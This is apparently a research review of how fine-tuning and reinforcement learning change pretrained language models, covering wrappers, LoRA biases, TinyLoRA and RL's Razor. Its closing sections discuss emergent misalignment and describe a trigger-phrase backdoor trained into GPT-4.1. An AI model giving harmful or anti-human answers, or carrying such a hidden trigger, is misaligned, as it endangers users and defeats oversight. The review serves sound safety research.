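Jain and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar. Markers before each string gave the task, such as counting, and the letter to count (a, b or c). They then fine-tuned the model to count only b. They chose what share of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a.

If every fine-tuning string has exactly one more b than a, the model can fit the data by learning to count b's, or by counting a's as before and adding one. For a string with four a's and five b's, both methods give 5. For a string with four a's and two b's, counting b's gives the right answer, 2, but counting a's and adding one gives 5. Testing the model on strings without the pattern therefore shows which method it uses.

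The outcome depended mainly on how often the model had counted b in pretraining. When b made up only 0.1% of the counting examples, the fine-tuned model did well on test strings with the pattern and badly on the others. It learned to count b properly only if some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern and the learning rate was a tenth, rather than a hundredth, of the pretraining rate. When b made up 10% or 30% of the counting examples, the model learned to count b even if most of the fine-tuning strings had the pattern. Its accuracy on b was not high before fine-tuning, so pretraining alone had not fully taught it the skill.

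The two changes have similar description lengths if we measure them in words. "Count b" replaces one letter of the old instruction, and "count a and add one" appends a short step. But under the definition Vergara-Browne and colleagues use, the program has access to the original model. If that model can already nearly count b, a short program can use that ability. If it has hardly ever counted b, a program that adds one to the count of a is probably shorter. On this measure, the results agree with the conjecture, although nobody has computed the lengths.

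### Where the old ability went

To locate the change, Jain and colleagues pruned the fine-tuned models, switching off the neurons whose removal most improved the old task of counting a. In models that had rarely counted b in pretraining and were then fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability, while accuracy on the new task fell.

They use the term "wrapper" for the small transformation that these neurons carried out. The model still counted occurrences of a, and the wrapper turned that count into the answer for the new task. Wrappers often sat in the later half of the network. The search used the old task to choose which neurons to remove, so some improvement on that task was expected. But pruning only removes parts, so it seems unlikely that removing a dozen neurons could build a working counter from nothing.

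A second method, probing, trains a linear classifier to read a quantity from a network's intermediate outputs. In most conditions, probes could read the count of *a* about as well after fine-tuning as before. They did worse when the model had rarely been trained to count *b* and had trained at the higher learning rate. A probe can find information that the network no longer uses. Jain and colleagues define a capability as an answer that a linear probe can read at some layer, so their claim that fine-tuning rarely alters capabilities covers some abilities that have no effect on the outputs.

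For a third check, the researchers used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so they knew exactly how the model counted a's before fine-tuning. It picked out the a's using attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from other positions in the text. Attention stayed on the a's after fine-tuning on b at the lower learning rate. It moved only at the higher rate, and only when none of the fine-tuning strings had the pattern.

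However, at the lower rate attention stayed on the a's even when counting them no longer gave the answer. That looks more like slow training than a preference for the simpler of two good solutions. Ten thousand steps at a hundredth of the pretraining rate add up to about 100 steps at the full rate, compared with 1,000 for the run at a tenth of the pretraining rate. If the two runs follow roughly the same path, the one with the lower rate has not gone as far. So some of the evidence for small, local changes may come from stopping early on a path that leads to larger ones. The test strings are better evidence of a preference, because in the runs where every string had the pattern, counting b would have fitted just as well.

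### How quickly the old ability returned

After the models had spent 10,000 steps learning to count b, Jain and colleagues also trained them again on the original task, a procedure they call reverse fine-tuning. As a baseline, they took a model that had learned to count b in pretraining and taught it to count a.

| Model | Steps until it counted a well |
|---|---|
| Had often counted b in pretraining | 100 to 1,000 |
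| Had rarely counted b in pretraining | about 3,000 |
| Baseline | about 4,500, at the higher learning rate only |

The ability came back in all these cases, but at different speeds. It returned most slowly when the model had rarely counted b, which is also the case where pruning had revealed a wrapper. In that case, reverse fine-tuning took only about a third fewer steps than the baseline. Gradient descent therefore does not necessarily remove a wrapper quickly, even when a dozen deletions can remove it.

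They repeated the test on language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. These models had learned to write stories with a plot twist on request, and fine-tuning then taught them not to. One method, filtering, removed the twists from the fine-tuning data, and two others added a further step to it. The control model had never seen twists in pretraining. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist as each model trained on twists again:

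| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher rate | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomisation, higher rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and randomisation, lower rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Filtering and mix-and-match, higher rate | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Control | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The models with randomisation give the fairest comparison, because they started at the same 12% as the control. They relearned twists faster, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Filtering alone left twists in 44% of stories, or 69% at the lower rate, so much of the behaviour was never removed. The samples also seem to have been small. All but one of the 28 percentages that Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one sixteenth, allowing for rounding, and the mix-and-match figure drops from 88% to 50% while the model is training to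 write twists. The loss is firmer evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, and the controls never reached the same level.

In both experiments, the pretrained ability persisted, at least in part, through training that did not reward keeping it. The behaviour added by fine-tuning was much easier to displace. Jain and colleagues suspect that safety training often adds only a wrapper, which later training could accidentally remove.

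### Simple features or familiar ones

The shortcut in the counting task was both an easy way to fit the data and close to something the model already did. To separate these two properties, an experiment needs a simple feature that was rare in pretraining and a more complex one that was common. Suppose a model pretrained on ordinary photographs is fine-tuned to sort pictures into two groups, each with its own dog breed and its own unusual coloured square in the corner. The square is the simpler feature, but the breeds were more common in pretraining. Testing the fine-tuned model on pictures that pair one group's breed with the other group's square would show which feature it relies on.

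*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that whether fine-tuning favours simple features depends on the training method. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, showed a strong bias towards simple features regardless of the task. LoRA consistently favoured features that were already prevalent in the pretraining data, which the paper calls a similarity bias. The abstract does not name the tasks or give the size of the difference, so the result supports treating the two biases separately but cannot be used to estimate their strength.

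If the result holds up, it is evidence against using low rank as a measure of simplicity. LoRA can make only low-rank changes, yet unlike full fine-tuning, it did not lead the model to rely on the simplest feature. A low-rank change can make a model use a complicated feature because a layer in a pretrained network may already represent something as complicated as a dog's breed by a single direction in its outputs. Connecting that direction to a new answer takes a rank-one change, the same as for a coloured square. This doesn't explain why full fine-tuning behaves differently, since it could make the same rank-one change.

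*Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* proposes that LoRA succeeds because its updates tend to stay low in stable rank even when the permitted rank is high, which keeps them small and aligned with pretrained structure. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of a matrix's directions divided by the square of the strongest, so many very weak directions hardly count. Generalisation got worse once the stable rank passed a threshold that depended on the task and model.

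Other work gives some evidence against a similarity bias. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA adds strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. This can still be compatible with a similarity bias, since a new direction in the weights can respond to an old feature. The bias is harder to reconcile with *From Behavior to Geometry*, in which Wang, He and Ling used LoRA to train language models to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. They found new directions in the middle layers' representations, at the words that mattered for the task, so LoRA does learn new features at least sometimes.

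Staying close to familiar features also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other skills. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when both did equally well on the new task. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *PEFT-Arena*, where they trained two language models on worked mathematical solutions. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with general ability averaged over tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning.

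| Model | Method | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full fine-tuning | +15.3 | −12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, rank 4 | +7.0 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, rank 16 | +9.6 | −12.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Full fine-tuning | +6.3 | −13.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | LoRA, rank 16 | −2.7 | −15.5 |

At rank 16, the Qwen model learned less with LoRA and forgot nearly as much. The Llama model got worse at both. The source of the answers seems to matter more than the method here. With reinforcement learning, the Qwen model gained more than 10 points in mathematics with either method, and its general ability rose slightly, as we would expect from Shenfeld and colleagues' account of on-policy training.

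### Do unrestricted changes have low rank?

A 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues suggests that SGD does not produce even approximately low-rank changes when their rank is unconstrained. This goes further than Shenfeld and colleagues' finding of full-rank changes, because a full-rank change can still consist mostly of a few directions. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), accounting for 90% of the variation in the weight changes from a full fine-tune of Llama-2-7B took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. With a typical rank of 16, that would be 160 to 1,600 directions.

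Not all of those directions are useful. *Shortcuts in the Tail* took fully fine-tuned language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and kept only the strongest directions of each change. On four classification benchmarks, this lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and always reduced the models' dependence on shortcuts, by up to a factor of five. The paper proposes that the response to a shortcut lies in the many weak directions. If so, shortcuts, which most people would call simple features, occupy the part of the change that looks most complex by rank. A comparison with LoRA trained at the same rank showed that low rank alone did not explain the effect, so it also matters which directions remain.

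### A model in which the preference can be calculated

In real networks, researchers can only infer a preference from the outcome. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) works out the preference exactly for a much simpler network. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to a wider range of starting weights.

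The network is a diagonal linear network. It receives D numbers, which play the part of features, and returns

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_D·x_D.

Each coefficient β is the product of a first-layer weight and an output weight, minus the product of a second such pair so that β can be negative. Pretraining sets these weights on one task. The output weights are then reset to a fixed size γ and the network's output to zero, so only the first-layer weights carry over from pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains both layers on a new task.

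With very small steps, training ends at the coefficients that fit the new data exactly and have the lowest total cost. The cost of giving a feature the coefficient z is

q(z) = (s/4) · (1 − √(1 + 4z²/s²) + (2z/s)·arcsinh(2z/s)).

Here s measures the feature's head start. If β_old is the feature's coefficient after pretraining,

s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_old/c)²)) + γ²,

where c is the overall size of the random weights before pretraining. The balance between the layers, λ, runs from −1, when the first layer starts at zero, to 1, when the output layer does.

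With c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a feature that pretraining gave a coefficient of 1 has s ≈ 2, while a feature that pretraining didn't use has s = 0.004. If the two are interchangeable on the new data, so that only the sum of their coefficients matters, minimising the cost divides the coefficient in proportion to s. The old feature gets 99.8% of it, so training at these settings relies almost entirely on the feature the model already used.

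The preference for old features has a limit. Giving the old feature a coefficient of 1 requires a change of size 0.23, and giving the new one the same coefficient requires a change of size 2.95. A solution that needs one new feature therefore requires a smaller change than one that needs 13 old features at the same strength. If no combination of old features fits the data, the network has to use new ones, however large the change.

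Other settings lead to different preferences:

| Setting | What fine-tuning prefers |
|---|---|
| First layer starts very small compared with the output layer, γ near 0 | A few features, whether old or new |
| Small c, with most of the weight in the first layer | Old features, roughly in proportion to their old strength |
| Very large c or γ | Many features, with no regard to pretraining |
| Between these extremes | A few of the old features |

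Anguita and colleagues prove that the preference for old features and the preference for few features trade off against each other. They describe the penalty with two exponents. The exponent on the new coefficient ranges from 1, which favours few features, to 2, which spreads the work over many. The exponent on the old coefficient ranges from 0, where pretraining is irrelevant, to −1, where doubling the old coefficient halves the penalty. The two exponents always sum to at least 1, so the strongest possible preference for either old features or few features rules out any preference for the other.

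This resembles the opposition between simplicity and similarity in the LoRA comparison, but here "simple" means having few features. Every feature in the diagonal network is a single input, so no feature is simpler than another.

The best balance between preferring old features and preferring few features depends on the task. In the calculations, 10% of the features were active in pretraining. When the new task used exactly those features, a stronger preference for old features gave lower error. When it used only a tenth of them, a somewhat weaker preference for old features combined with a stronger preference for few features gave lower error. This combination also helped when pretraining had too little data for the network to learn the original task accurately, because the network then had to correct what it had learned.

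### Does this carry over to deeper networks?

Anguita and colleagues pretrained the image network ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset and fine-tuned it on the remaining two. They did this for 50 random pairs of held-out classes. A smaller scale in the earlier layers and a smaller overall scale both improved accuracy on the new classes, as the theory predicts. Shrinking the output layer before fine-tuning helped at intermediate amounts of data. The ordering of the individual scales was not always consistent, and the experiment did not control how many features the new task needed or how many it shared with the old one.

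The internal measurements are more directly relevant to the conjecture. After fine-tuning with these adjustments, the last layer's outputs varied along fewer dimensions than before, and those dimensions lay mostly within the ones that pretraining had produced, so the network was mostly using a subset of its old features. Lippl and Lindsey had earlier found that rescaling the weights before fine-tuning made ResNets do this more, whereas vision transformers did it without any adjustment. Since language models are also transformers, this is weak evidence that they favour a few old features by default.

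The theory omits much of what happens in a language model. Developers usually keep a language model's output layer, while the diagonal network starts fine-tuning with its output layer reset. More importantly, the penalty applies to the whole new function, not to its difference from the old one, so the theory predicts which features the network reuses but not how much of its former behaviour it keeps.

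Features learned in pretraining can also hinder fine-tuning. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) analyses networks learning a target that depends on a single direction in the input. Stronger pretraining gave LoRA a better starting point but could slow SGD's progress from there. In the paper's experiments, later pretraining checkpoints sometimes did better on the original task but worse on the new one after fine-tuning.

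### A preference for what is already strong

The counting experiment and the diagonal network support the same version of the conjecture, in which how easily a model learns a change depends on what pretraining has made strong. A transformer that had already been trained to count b learned to count b, while one without that training reused its count of a. In the diagonal network, an old coefficient makes a feature easier to learn in a way that can be written down in advance. This version is better than a general appeal to simplicity, which could have explained either outcome of the counting experiment.

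Full fine-tuning's reported bias towards simple features fits less easily, because both the counting model and the diagonal network had all their weights free to move. Image and language models may already respond strongly to simple features such as colours or single words, even where these were rarely useful in pretraining. Full fine-tuning might then favour features that are strong in the pretrained network rather than those that are prevalent in the pretraining data. To test this, one could measure how strongly a model represents each feature before fine-tuning, then vary simplicity and frequency separately and compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at equal accuracy. The runs would also have to continue well after the model learns the new task, since a wrapper found after a short, slow fine-tune may be only the first part of a larger change.

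## How small a change is enough, and how small a change training makes

In Jain and colleagues' small transformers, removing about a dozen neurons could undo much of the effect of fine-tuning. For large language models, researchers have measured how small a useful change can be by counting either the bits in a program or the parameters that training may adjust. Both counts are very low, but neither measures the size of the change that unrestricted training makes.

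### Task complexity in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues wanted a precise version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it out. Alongside C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T with access to the model's weights θ, they define C(T_δ), where the program has no such access. The difference,

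I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

is the information the model contains about the task. On this definition, the hypothesis claims that many tasks have a high C(T_δ) but a low C(T_δ | θ).

Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated only C(T_δ | θ), by building programs that work. Some programs contain a prompt with a few worked examples, some contain training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them, and some contain the finished weights of a LoRA adapter. They compressed the text with the model itself, so a passage to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, while ordinary adapter weights take 16 bits each. They then kept each program unless another was both shorter and higher-scoring.

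On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, the pretrained models got between 2.6% and 29.6% right. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The script that runs a model with an empty prompt takes up 2,952 bits, so the improvement required only about 1,400 more. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Instruction following needed more bits, and the best scores came at slightly over 10 million (1.25 megabytes).

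Each of these figures is only an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist. We also can't calculate from them how many bits pretraining saves, because nobody has estimated C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that solves maths problems without a pretrained model.

The last few points of accuracy can require a very long program. The smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, reached its best GSM8K score after pretraining only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, roughly the size of all its weights. Once its developers had post-trained it, programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly improved the score further. The post-training data included GSM8K problems, which may explain part of this. Description length depends heavily on the starting model, so the same behaviour can require a far larger change to a pretrained model than to its post-trained successor.

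### Thirteen trainable parameters

Even at rank one, LoRA trains about three million numbers in a model with eight billion parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this to a handful with a method they call TinyLoRA. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks them by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest few pairs, written UΣVᵀ, and replaces the matrix W with

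W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The P's are small, fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u. All the weight matrices in the network can share these numbers, so u can be as low as one.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average reward more likely. Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and worked best with at least a million. The researchers suggest that the methods differ because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, whereas supervised training has to fit every detail of a written solution, including the many that don't affect the score.

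They also trained the same model on harder problems:

| Trainable parameters | GSM8K | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Thirteen parameters gave about two thirds of the average improvement from full fine-tuning. But the figures for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study with its own set-up, where the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Some of the jump from 76% to 91% may therefore come from the model adjusting to a prompt or answer format rather than reasoning better. Morris and colleagues add that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed more parameters than Qwen models to do as well on GSM8K.

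This work began with the idea of intrinsic dimension, which Morris and colleagues trace to Li and colleagues (2018) and Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020). We set θ = θ₀ + Pz, where P is a fixed random matrix and z has only d numbers, and train only z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which training z does nearly as well as training all the parameters.

A low intrinsic dimension means that the task imposes few conditions on the parameters. If it takes k exact conditions to describe a flat set of good solutions, a random subspace almost always meets that set when the subspace has at least k dimensions, and almost always misses it otherwise. In three dimensions, for example, a random line almost always hits a given plane, which takes one condition to describe, but almost always misses a given line, which takes two. TinyLoRA confines the change to each matrix's strongest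 directions instead of choosing directions at random from the whole parameter space, so it doesn't measure intrinsic dimension directly.

### Why a small working change may not be the one SGD makes

Most of the shortest programs in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' study contain prompts, which don't change the weights, so SGD could never produce them. The longer programs contain training data or adapter weights, but the study includes them because the researchers searched for short programs that scored well.

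Few-parameter training, like LoRA, rules out every larger change in advance, and it doesn't need gradient descent. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, which tries some values of the TinyLoRA coefficients, fits a statistical model to the resulting scores and uses it to choose the next values to try. The paper limited the search to roughly the region GRPO could have reached in its allotted steps. In tests on ten models, this method did about as well as GRPO or better when it trained up to four parameters. A good small change evidently exists in these cases, and a method without gradients can find it, so its existence can't be evidence of a bias in SGD.

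A low intrinsic dimension makes it harder to predict which solution training will find. If a task imposes only a hundred conditions on seven billion parameters, the solutions vary along nearly seven billion dimensions, and only a negligible fraction of those solutions lie in any particular small subspace.

Even when training is unrestricted, a change can look smaller than it is. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding in bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant digits. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 in this format leaves it at 1. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed identically, but training no longer left weights unchanged.

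### RL's Razor

The best-known claim about which change unrestricted training makes is RL's Razor, that on-policy reinforcement learning favours solutions close in KL to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model, OpenVLA-7B, on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with GRPO or supervised fine-tuning at different settings. The only reward was for success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They compared accuracy on the new task with accuracy on older skills, using six standard tests for the language model and opening and closing drawers for the robot.

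GRPO improved the new skill while the older ones stayed nearly constant. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks, but older skills declined, most sharply in mathematics.

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways. It trains on the model's own answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

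| | Model's own answers | Answers from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

Both methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting and a smaller KL shift for the same accuracy. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. In another test, supervised training on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning caused as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

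KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem is about KL(new‖old), but KL(old‖new) best predicted forgetting. Suppose the old model is right half the time, and training removes every wrong answer while keeping the right ones in the same proportions. KL(new‖old) is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, but KL(old‖new) is infinite, because the old model gives some probability to answers that the new one never produces. Real networks don't reach exactly zero probability, so both values stay finite. In the small image task, the two orders predicted forgetting almost equally well (R² of 0.93 and 0.96). Even so, the theorem doesn't show that on-policy training minimises KL(old‖new).

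### Later tests and objections

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently confirmed the main result on Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. On Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.5 points but lowered its score on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised its Countdown score by 60.4 points without lowering its score on the other tasks. Their runs normally included a KL penalty, but removing it mostly made no difference, so they too attribute the result to training on the model's own answers.

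The link between KL and forgetting was weaker in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. For Llama-3.2-1B:

| Training | KL(old‖new) | Points lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, original model's right answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| General knowledge, a larger model's right answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| General knowledge, GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Countdown, GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

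The last run had the largest KL divergence and showed no forgetting. This may be partly because KL is summed over an answer, so values aren't comparable between tasks whose answers differ in length. But the first two rows come from the same task, and there too the larger KL went with less forgetting.

The proposed mechanism also doesn't easily explain the first row. Chen and colleagues sampled answers from the original model and discarded the wrong ones, which by Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma gives the error-free distribution closest to that model. Training on these answers nevertheless moved the model almost ten times as far as GRPO did, so a nearby target doesn't guarantee a small change. This is probably because at most five answers per question represent the whole distribution poorly, and repeated training on them makes those particular answers much more likely than before. When Chen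 and colleagues drew fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing.

Reinforcement learning has limits as well. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, it also began to forget when the new task lay far from everything in the model's starting distribution. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found substantial forgetting in practice when they trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks in a row:

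| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a newer relative of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |

GRPO lost about half as much as supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison in RL's Razor holds, but reinforcement learning is not immune to forgetting. Luo and colleagues misread RL's Razor as a claim about the KL penalty, which Shenfeld and colleagues did not use in training.

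Their better objection is about where to measure KL. They argue that divergence on the new task can stand in for forgetting only if the old tasks resemble the new one. For an old task whose reward lies between 0 and 1, they prove that

loss of average reward ≤ √(H·D/2),

where H is the maximum answer length in tokens (fragments of text) and D is the average KL(old‖new) per token on that task's own questions. The bound is loose. With 1,000 tokens and a divergence of only 0.0001 nats per token, it still allows a loss of 22 percentage points. But it uses the old task's questions, which is where forgetting happens. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the new task because nobody can list everything a large model was able to do before. Their measure has a blind spot as a result. In the French example, always answering in French and doing so only for cooking have the same KL on cooking questions, so RL's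 Razor has nothing to say about which one training reaches.

### What a KL penalty does to three answers

Developers often add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning deliberately. For a given question, let p(y) be the old probability of answer y, R(y) its reward and q the new distribution. Training then aims to maximise

J(q) = Σ q(y)·R(y) − β·Σ q(y)·log(q(y)/p(y)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define

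q*(y) = p(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y)·exp(R(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β·log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β·log Z. If we substitute this into J, the terms with p cancel:

J(q) = β·log Z − β·Σ q(y)·log(q(y)/q*(y)).

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of q from q*, which is zero if q = q* and positive otherwise. The best new policy is therefore q*, the old policy multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled.

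Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A is wrong and scores 0, while B and C are right and score 1.

| β | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.406 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.849 | 0.094 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

B stays nine times as likely as C however weak the penalty is, because both earn the same reward. As β approaches zero, the solution approaches the old distribution with the wrong answer removed. RL's Razor predicts that training without a penalty will end at the same distribution. Its KL(new‖old) is log 10, or 2.3 nats. Supervised training on examples that all give answer C would also produce a perfect score, but with a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats.

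If only C is right, it becomes more probable than A once 1/β exceeds log 90, which happens when β falls below about 0.22. C's probability rises sharply as β falls, from 0.36 at β = 0.25 to 0.60 at β = 0.2 and more than 0.99 at β = 0.1.

### Bringing out an ability or creating one

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use this solution to ask whether post-training gives a model new abilities. They call the quantity

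average energy + β·KL(q‖p)

a free energy, with energy equal to minus the reward. Minimising it is the same as maximising J, and β acts as a temperature. Unlike Watanabe's free energy, this one applies to distributions over answers and doesn't mention parameters. Two sets of weights that give the same answers have the same free energy, so it can't explain why SGD would reach one rather than the other.

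On this view, a sudden improvement can come from reweighting answers the model already gave occasionally, as with C in the example. Li and Liu call this elicitation. They call it creation when training makes possible a behaviour that the model couldn't practically have produced before. The formula alone doesn't separate the two, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, and a small enough β could make any of them dominant. In practice, though, training can only reward answers that are sampled. With four samples per question, an answer with probability 0.01 turns up about 4% of the time, so reinforcement learning will probably find it over many rounds. An answer with probability one in a billion will almost certainly never appear.

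The account is less informative about supervised fine-tuning. Li and Liu define the energy of an answer as −β·log(p_demo/p), where p_demo is the answer's probability among the training examples and p is its probability under the old model. The formula then reproduces the distribution of the training examples exactly, whatever it is, provided the old model gave all of those answers some probability. Because the formula is consistent with almost any outcome, it can't predict that fine-tuning will make a small change.

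An explicit KL penalty is also a designer's choice and not a bias of SGD. If a penalised run ends close to the original model, the optimiser has only followed an objective that rewards closeness. In practice the penalty may be very weak. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.05, which in the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e²⁰, about 485 million. Even if the old model gave a wrong answer 90% of the time, the best policy at that setting almost never gives it. This fits their finding that removing the penalty usually changed little. Their models stayed close to where they started mainly because they were trained on their own answers, which is also a developer's choice.

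## Narrow training that changes a model broadly

Fine-tuning a model on answers about one subject can change its answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions and sometimes promoted anti-human views. They called this emergent misalignment, with "misaligned" meaning that a model acts against human values. As in the French example, the training data were consistent with either a change limited to one subject or a change everywhere.

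### Insecure code and its controls

The dataset has 6,000 requests to complete a program, each with an answer that contains a hidden security flaw. In an example from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the program should fetch alerts only from a company's own web addresses. The answer checks how an address begins but not how it ends, so an attacker's address could pass.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that models stay aligned after fine-tuning on very similar but secure code, so training on code is not enough to cause the effect. Models also stay aligned after fine-tuning on insecure code if the requests explain that it is for teaching. The outcome therefore depends on the apparent reason for the flaws as well as the flaws themselves.

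To measure misalignment, researchers usually ask the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code. Another language model then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Tan and colleagues discard answers that score below 30 for coherence and count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 50 for alignment. Other groups use stricter limits, so the share of misaligned answers isn't comparable between studies.

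Other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, have similar effects. Tan and colleagues produced some misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by training it to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Insecure code had the strongest effect of the three datasets they tried. The effects were weaker in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and in Qwen2.5-32B.

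### Is the broad change the simpler one?

One hypothesis is that a general shift in character is simpler than a change that affects only code. "Give harmful answers" is a shorter instruction than "give harmful answers when the request is about code, and otherwise behave as before". If both changes fit the training data equally well, a preference for simple changes would favour the general one.

But specifying the condition may take only a few extra bits, as in the French example, because a language model surely has an internal signal for code already. Ordinary training can also teach a model a condition when fitting the data requires one. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 insecure examples that contained a trigger phrase and 6,000 secure ones that didn't. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger was present and aligned answers otherwise. It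 had learned the condition, but the behaviour it learned for that condition was still broad.

To test the hypothesis, researchers would need both a broad and a narrow change to the same model. Ordinary fine-tuning supplies the broad one. For the narrow one, they could penalise any change in the model's answers on other subjects, and remove the penalty once the model has learned the task. They would then have to compare:

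- **Loss.** If the broad change fits the training data better, simplicity isn't needed to explain why SGD prefers it.
- **Size.** At equal loss, the simpler change by distance is the one that moves the weights less.
- **Robustness.** If random noise in the weights raises the loss more slowly after one change than after the other, that solution probably fills a larger volume, which is what the free-energy account would favour.

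Continuing to train the narrow model without the penalty would also show whether it drifts towards the broad solution.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared general and narrow misalignment directly. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they found the general kind much easier to achieve, by measures of efficiency and stability. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis, though a solution can be easy to reach without having a short description.

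### Searching for a better-aligned solution

Zhang and colleagues looked for a different end point without adding a penalty. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, lowering the learning rate smoothly in some runs, restarting it partway in some, and moving it up and down in cycles in others. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned. A large gap between two such runs could indicate a solution that fits the bad advice without changing the model broadly.

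| Evaluation questions | Number of questions | Mean alignment score | Largest gap in favour of a lower-loss run |
|---|---|---|---|
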